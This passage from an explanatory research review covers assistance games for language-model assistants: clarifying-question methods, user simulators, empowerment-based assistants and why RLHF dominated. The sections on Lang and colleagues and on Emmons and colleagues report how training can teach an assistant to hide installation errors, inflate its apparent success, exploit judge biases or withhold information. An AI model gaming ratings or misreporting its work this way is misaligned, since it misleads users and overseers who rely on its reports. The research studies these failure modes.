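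### Similar answers with fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. One language model played the user and was given the intended meaning of each question, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with three other methods. ReAct, a common way of running agents, has the model write out its reasoning before each action. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that scores questions only by how much they reduce uncertainty. The third method asks questions until its uncertainty falls below a set level. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the same word limits for REVOIR and REIGN.

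| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |
| Sees the right answer in advance | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

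The interactive methods have similar scores, but REVOIR demands less of the user, especially when corrections are allowed. In that case it was the only method that needed less from the user in total, as the film example predicts, and this held at every word limit except the tightest. Whether that makes it better depends on how much the user's attention matters. With corrections allowed, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR came out ahead once each question or correction was penalized by more than 0.002 points.

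More computation could also raise the score. When the first answer was final, a version of ReAct that drafted 20 responses per turn scored 0.564, higher than any setting of REVOIR, but it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting.

REVOIR gave the best answers when the first answer was final, even with an inattentive simulated user who dismissed one question in five with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model of the user did not allow for such replies.

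With some reasoning switched on, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite unexpectedly did better by answering at once than with any interactive method. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The grader did not mark answers down for covering other meanings, so a long list was a safe choice. Such a list can also make sense for the user. If a list of two names is worth 0.9 out of 1 under either reading, a question is worth asking only if the penalty for asking is below 0.1. But an assistant can't cover every meaning at once when it is asked to book a flight or delete a file.

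The conversations used a simulated user, not a live one. Nine people from a university read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The researchers dropped one person's responses because of a duplication error. The other eight people's verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was stricter, rejecting 18 answers, ten of which people would have accepted. When the eight compared two answers to the same question, they called 39 of 96 pairs equally good and agreed with the grader on 41 of the other 57. The simulation is therefore a reasonable stand-in for someone reading a transcript, but these results don't show how people would react to being asked three questions about a film.

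### Breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

REVOIR's advantage was much larger in ADAPT, where an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the meal satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues represented the assistant's beliefs either as a set of weighted, complete profiles of the person or as a separate probability for each preference, which let the assistant become sure about the milk while still unsure about the toast. In some tests, they also showed REVOIR the full preferences of a group of example people.

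| Method | Satisfied, people in the example group | Satisfied, other people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned for the task | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Asks at every opportunity | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
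| REVOIR, whole profiles, with examples | 49.5% | 50.2% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences after asking about two questions, while the fine-tuned assistant satisfied about 44% after asking nearly five times as many. The 56% is the fairer figure for a new user, because the 59% comes from tests in which the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the user's true profile, without identifying it as theirs.

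It is less clear that the decision rule produced the gain. Without examples, REVOIR with whole profiles did no better than ReAct, and each asked roughly two questions. Giving each preference its own probability added about 16 points, and the examples added about 7 more. No version kept these separate probabilities but replaced the value-of-information rule with a simpler one, so the test can't separate the effect of choosing when to ask from the effect of keeping better track of the answers.

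The assistant also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, because a one-step calculation is hard to apply when questions and actions alternate. In this test, it therefore couldn't gain the advantage that Rohin Shah and colleagues found in mixing questions with work, such as starting on the toast while waiting to learn about the milk. The rivals could ask at any time, which should have favoured them.

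### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models that reason for longer notice less often that a request is ambiguous. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked few clarifying questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they had first understood it.

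The pattern may not hold for every kind of task. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested agents on long web searches in which several people or things could fit the description at various points. When Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro went from medium to high effort, the share of these ambiguities that it caught rose from 37.2% to 47.3%, still less than half. A model that reads more carefully can find the competing candidates in the search results, whereas a short factual question contains nothing that points to its other meaning.

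A prompt can affect how much a model asks. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on tasks with missing details and could question either a supervisor or an executive, whose time was more expensive. It completed 64.9% of the intermediate steps with the supervisor and 56% with the executive, but gained more from each question to the executive. The model responded sensibly to the difference without any explicit calculation. These experiments used small models or models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they do not show how much of the calculation the strongest models now need to leave to a separate program.

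### Ask the user or check the world?

An assistant doesn't need to ask the user about everything it doesn't know. A customer who wants "a later flight" can explain whether that means later today or another day, but the assistant can check the airline's system to see whether the ticket allows changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and found that 89.1% of the missing information was about the world and 10.9% about the user. The split would probably be different for a task such as planning a party, where less of the needed information is in a database.

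Their method, PROUR, chooses between acting, asking the user and checking the world. It writes several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates, under each, how likely the agent would be to take each possible next action. It then measures how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy, H, which is 0 if one action is certain and about 0.69 if two are equally likely. With pₖ for the probabilities under interpretation k and p̄ for their average over all interpretations,

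uncertainty about the user = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

uncertainty about the world = average of H(pₖ).

Suppose "a later flight" has two interpretations. If the agent would certainly search today's flights under one and tomorrow's under the other, each H(pₖ) is 0 and H(p̄) is 0.69. All the uncertainty is about the user, so the agent should ask. If the agent is instead equally likely to change the ticket or refuse under either interpretation, all three entropies are 0.69. The uncertainty about the user is then 0, and the agent should look up the rules. When both kinds of uncertainty are high, PROUR asks the user first, because what it needs to check may depend on the reply.

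On 165 tasks with simulated customers, PROUR's success rate averaged 28.17% across the two domains, compared with 23.60% for the best earlier method and 17.40% for the same agent without help. PROUR also needed about two fewer steps per task than that earlier method. Li and colleagues trained a small model to word the questions and left the agent unchanged, but a larger model without that training worded them equally well, with 28.80% success. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised success from 37% to 48%.

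The evidence that agents benefit from both sources of information is stronger than the evidence that the entropy formula helps. When Li and colleagues replaced the formula with a prompt telling a language model to choose between acting, asking and checking, success fell only to 25.75%, a difference of about five tasks across 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

PROUR also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. It asks or checks whenever uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, whether the next action is a harmless search or the cancellation of a nonrefundable ticket. REVOIR does account for how bad a mistake would be, but it cannot yet alternate freely between questions and actions, as the robot that made the crust before Alice came home could.

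## Can language models be trained this way, and would it stop them deceiving users?

REVOIR and PROUR leave the language model unchanged and calculate when it should ask a question. A developer could instead train the model in an assistance game, so that it learns to ask because good questions earn reward. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to do this at the end of their Minecraft paper, but they did not try it on a language model. Other researchers have built most of the parts, usually without calling the result an assistance game.

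### A conversation as a game

In the outline, chat messages are the actions, and the state is everything the user and the assistant have written. They take turns until the user ends the conversation. θ is a written task description, drawn from a large collection of things people might want done. A language model reads the description and plays the user, perhaps after extra training on real chats, while the assistant sees only the messages. When the conversation ends, another language model compares it with the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. In a version for programmers, θ is a set of tests, and the reward depends on whether the finished code passes them.

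Like REVOIR, an assistant trained this way has a reason to ask clarifying questions, because an answer can raise its chance of doing the right task. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary RLHF discourages such questions. Raters compare single replies, and a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question that hasn't yet helped the user.

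The outline does not specify a learning algorithm, although that choice decided whether the Minecraft assistant learned to help at all.

### Scoring a question by what follows it

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on short factual questions with one round of clarification. Each starting question is ambiguous, such as one about "football", so different users may want different answers. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users, each assigned one of the acceptable answers, reply to every clarifying question, and the model then answers each user. The score for a clarifying question or a direct answer is the share of users who get their assigned answer. If two users mean different sports, a direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 0.5, while a question that separates the two meanings can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages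 unnecessary questions.

The researchers then used these scores in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. They measured success by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and incorrect answers.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
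| Always asks, learned by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions scored as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions scored by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, scored by the final answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring by the final answer clearly taught the models to ask better questions. Much of the gain disappeared when a model could choose whether to ask, which it did about 60% of the time.

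The setup has a hidden goal, a second player and a reward for the result, but it allows only one question and gives the user nothing to do except reply. The simulated user is also given the correct answer before it replies, whereas a real person who asks who played Santa in a film doesn't know the actor's name. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint strongly at it. Scores rose by 12 to 15 points on questions with only one right answer, about as much as on the ambiguous ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from hints that real users could not have given.

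### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same principle to longer conversations. To score a possible reply, their method has a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reply's reward is the average over these continuations of

task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement score.

The task score compares the result with a reference solution, and a language model gives the engagement score. The length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, weighted by λ. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated the user and was given the goal, while the assistant, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had to infer it.

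This is an assistance game in most respects, with a hidden goal, a second player and a reward for the whole interaction. Like the fruit-collecting networks, the assistant has no explicit belief. The engagement score departs further from the theory because it rewards the assistant for seeming interested, even if that does not improve the result.

In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, and the code fails the tests. The trained model asks about the details first, and its code passes all the tests. A reward based on the helpfulness of a single reply scores the untrained model's response higher, while the reward based on the next two or three turns scores the questions much higher.

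Wu and colleagues report that their trained models performed tasks 18.5% better on average than the best untrained alternative, which was the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. With one version of the training, success rose from 11% to 13% on coding problems and from 12.5% to 16.5% on mathematics problems. Engagement scores rose much more, but the training had rewarded engagement directly.

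The evidence from real users is stronger. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, each with the original model, a model only prompted to ask questions, or the trained assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than with the prompted model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. About 57% of people who used the trained assistant rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. One participant complained of having to repeat information, so training had not entirely stopped the assistant from asking needless questions.

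A separate test, using questions unlike those the assistant was trained on, showed the same weakness. The assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Training with an unrealistically helpful user

A language model playing a user tends to be cooperative and to write clear, well-organised messages, while real people rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get annoyed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues measured how much this matters by training several assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with.

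Their method is the closest of these to Laidlaw and colleagues' outline. A language model summarises the user's goal in each of many real conversations. The simulated user and two judge models receive this goal, and the judges score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The assistant, a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, receives only the messages. One simulator is a language model instructed to play a user. Another is the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

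In the user study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The table shows how often they preferred the first assistant named, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Preferred |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
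| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with the role-player | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |

Training with the role-player made no detectable difference to real people, although it seemed very successful in simulation. The judges' average score for the assistant rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the role-player was also the test partner. When the fine-tuned simulator was the test partner, the same assistant scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator it trained on could easily miss this gap.

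Improving the role-player helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues gave it real opening messages and then a variety of personalities. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items, the one trained with the best of these role-players 57.7%, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 61.5%. Using a larger and more capable role-player did not significantly improve the result further, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 60.7% to 64.8%. The extra capacity seems to help only when the simulator has real behaviour to learn from. This agrees with the Minecraft results, in which human models trained on recordings produced better assistants than human models that maximised reward.

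CollabLLM also trained with a role-player, and real people still preferred the result. The two experiments used different assistants, rewards and measures, so they don't show why the outcomes differed. Wu and colleagues' rewards for brevity and engagement may have taught habits that people like even if the simulated user is unrealistic. Suh and colleagues' participants also compared one reply at a time, as raters do in RLHF. Their choices show which assistant they preferred to continue with, but not whether they ended up with the text they wanted.

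*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) presented simulated users that also rate the assistant. Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the last reply, including a score from 1 to 5. The simulator was trained on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. These had no such ratings, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from what the users had written.

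Naous and colleagues compared their three simulators' ratings with those that people had given in 909 tutoring and writing conversations. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40 for the simulators and 0.24 to 0.34 for role-players of the same sizes, though the difference was not statistically significant at the largest size. The simulators' ratings are therefore informative but far from a substitute for asking people.

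The ratings also served as the reward for training a very small assistant, which raised the share of WildBench items it satisfied from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with a separate judge gave about the same result (41.1%) but used more than twice as much computation. No real users tried the resulting assistants.

Using the simulated user's ratings also changes what the assistant learns to achieve. The judge in Laidlaw and colleagues' outline decides whether the assistant completed the task. Naous and colleagues' simulator rates the assistant on the impression a user would form, and they deliberately limited its private thoughts to things a user could notice. An assistant that concealed a bug could therefore still get the highest rating.

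### When a hidden failure earns a better rating

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem with rewarding an assistant for the impression it gives. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log has no entry for the program, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it.

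Suppose that half of all attempts fail. Suppose also that a working program is worth 6 to the user, doing nothing 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. When the log is silent, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing, so she expects a silent log to be worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| The assistant's policy | Average true value | Average value as she sees it |
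|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would train the assistant to hide errors, because hiding them gets the best ratings from the user. This would change only if she thought that at least 80% of silent logs hid a failure. The assistant could learn to hide errors without intending to deceive her, because training reinforces whatever she rates highly.

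Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the assistant appears to perform better by making the user overestimate it more. If users are too suspicious of silent logs, the assistant may instead learn to print long reports that they don't want, just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting going through last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

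They proved that if RLHF in their model selects a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the selected policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater and that the algorithm has unlimited data. The result also applies to DPO.

One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater can and cannot see. In four small simulated tests, this led to the truly best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never found it. The remedy failed in the other test because the rater's choices were consistent with more than one reward function. It also requires knowing what raters believe about the things they can't see, and nobody knows this exactly for real people.

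Emmons and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as showing that language models learn to mislead people when trained to optimise human feedback.

### What the judge can check

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that their outline would weaken this incentive because the user's opinion is no longer the reward. If the assistant failed but convinced the simulated user that it had succeeded, a judge with the task description would still give it a low score. Hidden tests would also give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice. In the installation example, a judge that checked whether the program ran and how hard any failure was to fix would score the policies by their true values. Showing errors would earn 1 and hiding them 0.5, so the assistant would learn to show them.

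But this works only if the judge has access to what happened. A judge given the user's exact goal but only the log she reads can't distinguish a hidden failure from an installation that never took place. If it interprets silence as she does, it will give hiding errors the same inflated score of 2.5. The reward in an assistance game depends on both the goal and the state of the world, and the task description provides only the goal. Any judge that reads only the conversation could likewise accept an assistant's false report that all the tests passed.

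Even when a judge has full access, its score is only a proxy for what the user wants. For documents, Wu and colleagues score the overlap in wording with an existing article, so the assistant could lose points for an equally good article in different words. Suh and colleagues evaluated their assistants on WildBench with different judges from those used in training, because an assistant can learn to exploit a particular judge's biases. Tests are harder to pass through persuasive wording, but they cover only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

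The protection therefore comes from checking results rather than from the assistance game itself. Developers could also show RLHF raters the results of hidden tests, or reward a model for passing them without simulating a user. The game adds a reason for the model to find out which result the user wants. If the reward came from the simulated user's ratings, as in Naous and colleagues' most efficient setup, the game would have the same weakness as RLHF.

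None of this has been tested directly. The four training studies measured task success, engagement and preferences, not whether the assistants became more honest. Naous and colleagues mention a more direct approach by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who had a judge score each turn as part of an effort to reduce deceptive behaviour.

### Hiding information for the user's benefit

Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant may keep information from the user even when the reward is exactly right and the assistant plays optimally. They say that an action interferes with the user's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave her more information. They identify three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

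An assistant may hide some information to communicate something more useful. For example, an assistant that has tested several programs for a user might be unable to send her messages but able to remove details from the list she sees. If both understand that a missing file size means the program is faulty, the assistant can remove the size to warn her, which helps her more than knowing the size would. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some optimal pair of policies for the user and assistant, the assistant never interferes with what the user observes, provided that interference is judged by everything the assistant's whole policy reveals. Its individual actions may still look like obstruction to someone who doesn't know what a missing detail means.

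An assistant may also hide something to learn what the user prefers. If a shopper always takes the cheaper of two lamps, the assistant can't learn her taste from her choices. It could hide the prices once to learn which style she likes, then furnish the rest of the house in that style. The assistant loses this reason to hide prices if she can tell it what she likes, or if she chooses with its need to learn in mind.

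The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 is choosing between two options, one of which is always better, by either 2 or 6 points with equal probability. If she knows the exact difference, she chooses wrongly 12% of the time when it is 2 and almost never when it is 6, and gains 3.87 points on average. If she knows only that the average difference is 4, she chooses wrongly about 2% of the time and gains 3.93. An assistant that maximises her reward would therefore hide the exact difference.

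Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. Real users don't know a language model's policy. They would see only that it had left something out, and couldn't easily tell whether it did so for their benefit. The last example also requires the assistant to model the user's mistakes accurately. If it underestimated her judgement, it would withhold information she could have used well.

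Scoring the assistant on the true goal can therefore remove a reason to hide failures without making it open about everything. A developer who wants openness for its own sake would have to reward it directly or require it with a separate rule.

### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant can try to increase the user's control over what happens next, as the AvE method does, instead of inferring a goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures this control by the mutual information between a person's action now and the state of the world later, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If she is equally likely to choose either of two doors that lead to different rooms, her choice provides one bit of information about where she will be. If a box blocks one door and she ends up in the same room either way,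 her choice provides none. An assistant that moves the box therefore increases her control, whichever room she wants.

Their objective, effective empowerment, adds this up over time:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here s⁺ is a future state and I is mutual information. "Effective" means the calculation uses what the person tends to do, not everything she could do. AvE estimated empowerment by simulating random actions, whereas Myers and colleagues train neural networks to estimate it from experience.

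They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game about cooking together, with a simulated human that imitated recorded players. These were the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

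Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference assistant was no better than a random one in two of them and much worse in the third, so the result is weak evidence against inferring goals in general.

Myers and colleagues also proved that empowerment can substitute for reward under certain conditions. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the horizon is long enough, her average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that she can reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The second assumption is itself a prior over goals, and it is unrealistic because most states, such as most arrangements of a kitchen, are of no use to anyone.

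*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to code completion. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives her little control over the finished program, so the assistant can type them for her. It should stop when she has a real choice to make. To create training examples, the method cuts a program off at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation is. It keeps the longest stretch from the cut whose total probability is above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest three words and stop.

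The method needs no ratings, simulated users or descriptions of goals. In tests with a language model playing the programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

Eighteen people then tried both this assistant and an alternative, without knowing which was which. The alternative was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 preferred the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the alternative, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so each person accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the alternative. People seem to have liked it mainly because it interrupted them less. This study also used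 a much lower threshold, about 0.06, so the assistant often continued well past the point where it could reliably predict what they wanted.

How hard a choice is to predict is only a rough guide to how much it matters. A variable's name can be hard to predict but make no difference to the program, while one predictable symbol can introduce a serious bug. Ellis and colleagues trained on attempted solutions without removing the incorrect ones, so the assistant could learn to complete common mistakes. It has no incentive to impress the user, because her opinion is not part of the objective, but it also has no incentive to warn her about those mistakes.

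Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer options for holidays. An assistant that only tried to keep their options open might discourage them from having one. It would have to learn something about their goals to recognise that they would gladly give up those options.

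## Why did assistance games influence debate more than the training of deployed models?

In October 2019, Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers that presents assistance games as the basis for safer AI. The book brought the framework into public debate about AI risk, while chatbot developers relied on RLHF. The best-supported explanation is that RLHF could work from people's judgements of single replies, whereas an assistance game also needed a model of the user and a description of everything the user might want. Computation also mattered, but it cannot fully explain the difference in influence.

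### Russell's three principles

Russell restates the book's argument in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Most AI research follows what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks researchers were wrong to apply a definition of human intelligence to machines. It makes sense to call people intelligent if they achieve their objectives, because people are entitled to have their own. He argues that machines are not, and that they should pursue our objectives, which we can seldom write down completely. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is to maximise clicks, it can learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

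He proposes three principles instead, and each corresponds to a part of the game.

| Russell's principle | In an assistance game |
|---|---|
| "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." | The assistant receives the human's reward and no other |
| "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." | Only the human sees θ, and the assistant starts from a prior |
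| "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." | The assistant updates its belief after each human action |

The second principle departs furthest from earlier practice. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but most of them still treated the objective as known. Russell finds this hard to understand, since many of the problems they studied had no precise objective. For example, a system that recommends medical treatments has to consider what patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, which it does not know in advance. In his new model, the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while they use it.

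The principles soon reached readers outside computer science. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compared them to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, "but with less naivete". Opponents also took them seriously. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute first raised the problem of fully updated deference to try to persuade Russell's centre at Berkeley that the centre's preferred approach would fail, and Astral Codex Ten explained the problem to its readers in 2022. Researchers were still building on the framework in 2026. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied how players learn in repeated assistance games, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derived REVOIR from a conversational assistance game.

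This attention did not always mean agreement. In the 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said the off-switch paper had "not really" convinced the AI researchers it was aimed at. By his account, the sceptics turned to other subjects without changing their minds. Some had wanted to protect research funding, which had collapsed once before when AI failed to live up to the hype of the 1980s. But existential risk became a more respectable subject. In 2015, few AI researchers knew much about it, and it was close to taboo. Hadfield-Menell thinks the paper and others like it arguably helped to change that, though nobody can separate their effect from that of other developments in AI during those years.

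The field also stayed small. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an undated entry in a review of AI safety research, lists only five papers. Two of them are the empowerment papers by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, which describe assistants that do not infer a goal.

### What developers used instead

Laidlaw and colleagues describe training that ends in RLHF or a variant as the dominant way to make a general assistant, and assistance games as a poorly studied alternative. Ma and colleagues go further, writing that assistance games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents", which is no longer literally true. REVOIR applies one to a language model without training the model, and CollabLLM trained a model with most of the parts of an assistance game. Both are research systems. Companies keep many details of their training private, so published research cannot show whether any of them has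 tried assistance games on a product.

A deployed chatbot may behave like the assistant in the game, for example by asking which film a user means or noticing that a request has two readings. This is weak evidence about how its developers trained it. They could have asked raters to reward good questions, collected conversations containing them, or written an instruction. As the LHAW experiment showed, a model can respond sensibly to the downside of asking a question without any formula for the question's value. Showing that a product's behaviour derives from assistance games would require an account of its training.

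### Judging a reply is easier than simulating a user

On TalkRL, Rohin Shah explained why human feedback is attractive. A handwritten reward function has to be right in every situation that could arise, and no designer checks them all. With human feedback, people only have to judge particular situations, either by saying what the system should do or by choosing which of two videos shows better behaviour.

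Shah's example was BASALT, a competition in which entrants trained agents to do things in Minecraft such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it. The organisers supplied no reward function. Entrants could write their own or use demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. The winning team wrote a lot of code by hand and used more than 80,000 labelled images, while the runner-up came close with a more general learning method. AssistanceZero needed a program that could count the incorrect blocks in an unfinished house, and no comparable program exists for scoring how picturesque a waterfall is.

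RLHF for language models makes the judgement simpler still, because raters judge only the last reply and need not predict what the user would do next. In an assistance game somebody has to make that prediction, because the value of asking the user a question depends on the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, published a year after the CIRL paper, for the usual single-agent formulation of RLHF.

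Suppose a developer wants to compare two replies to each of 1,000 requests. RLHF takes 2,000 replies and 1,000 judgements. To score the replies by how the conversations turn out, the developer might simulate five continuations of each reply, with three user messages and three assistant messages in each continuation. That adds 60,000 messages, and the quality of the scores depends on how closely the simulated user matches real users. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a language model playing the user, real people liked it no better than the untrained version.

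This explanation fits the early years well. It is less convincing for a large company today, which has records of millions of real conversations, while Laidlaw and colleagues had only 18 recorded games. But those records only show how people responded to the assistant they had, and a new assistant may ask questions that the old one never asked. Human raters could also compare whole conversations instead of single replies, though they would have more to read and would find it harder to tell which message made one conversation better.

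### Was computation the obstacle?

Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons why so few researchers have used assistance games to train assistants. One is the human model, and the other is planning under uncertainty, which most researchers consider intractable. They think these difficulties led people to dismiss the method for complex tasks. A contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, likes the approach but also says that inference becomes impractical as the environment grows and the task gets longer.

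The dates offer rough evidence that computation was not the only obstacle. If it had been, practice should have started to change after July 2025, when AssistanceZero handled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. But in a paper revised in 2026, Ma and colleagues still say the framework had not reached language-model agents, which they attribute to its assumption of fixed, predefined preferences rather than to computation.

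The test has two weaknesses. Companies may need more than a year and a half to adopt a new method, and AssistanceZero removed the computational obstacle only for a game with a fixed list of actions and a score that a program can calculate.

A better argument against this explanation is that developers rarely need exact solutions. RLHF does not guarantee the best possible policy, and companies use it because the result is good enough. They could have accepted an approximate solution to an assistance game for the same reason. Wu and colleagues did so with CollabLLM, which looks a few turns ahead without calculating a belief. The hardness results explain why experiments with exact solutions stayed small, but they did not prevent anyone from training with approximate ones.

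Running costs can also keep a workable method out of a product. On TalkRL, Shah gave the example of recommender systems. A simple system might rank a post with about a million arithmetic operations, whereas GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, needs several hundred billion for each word. Ranking posts by asking such a model what would be good for the user could therefore cost about ten million times as much. Assistants that reason explicitly about the user also multiply their running costs. With five readings of a request and five possible questions, REVOIR has to simulate 25 replies and draft an answer to each before it decides whether to ask. Computation has become much cheaper since Shah's estimate, but a 25-fold increase would still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

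### When the reward leaves something out

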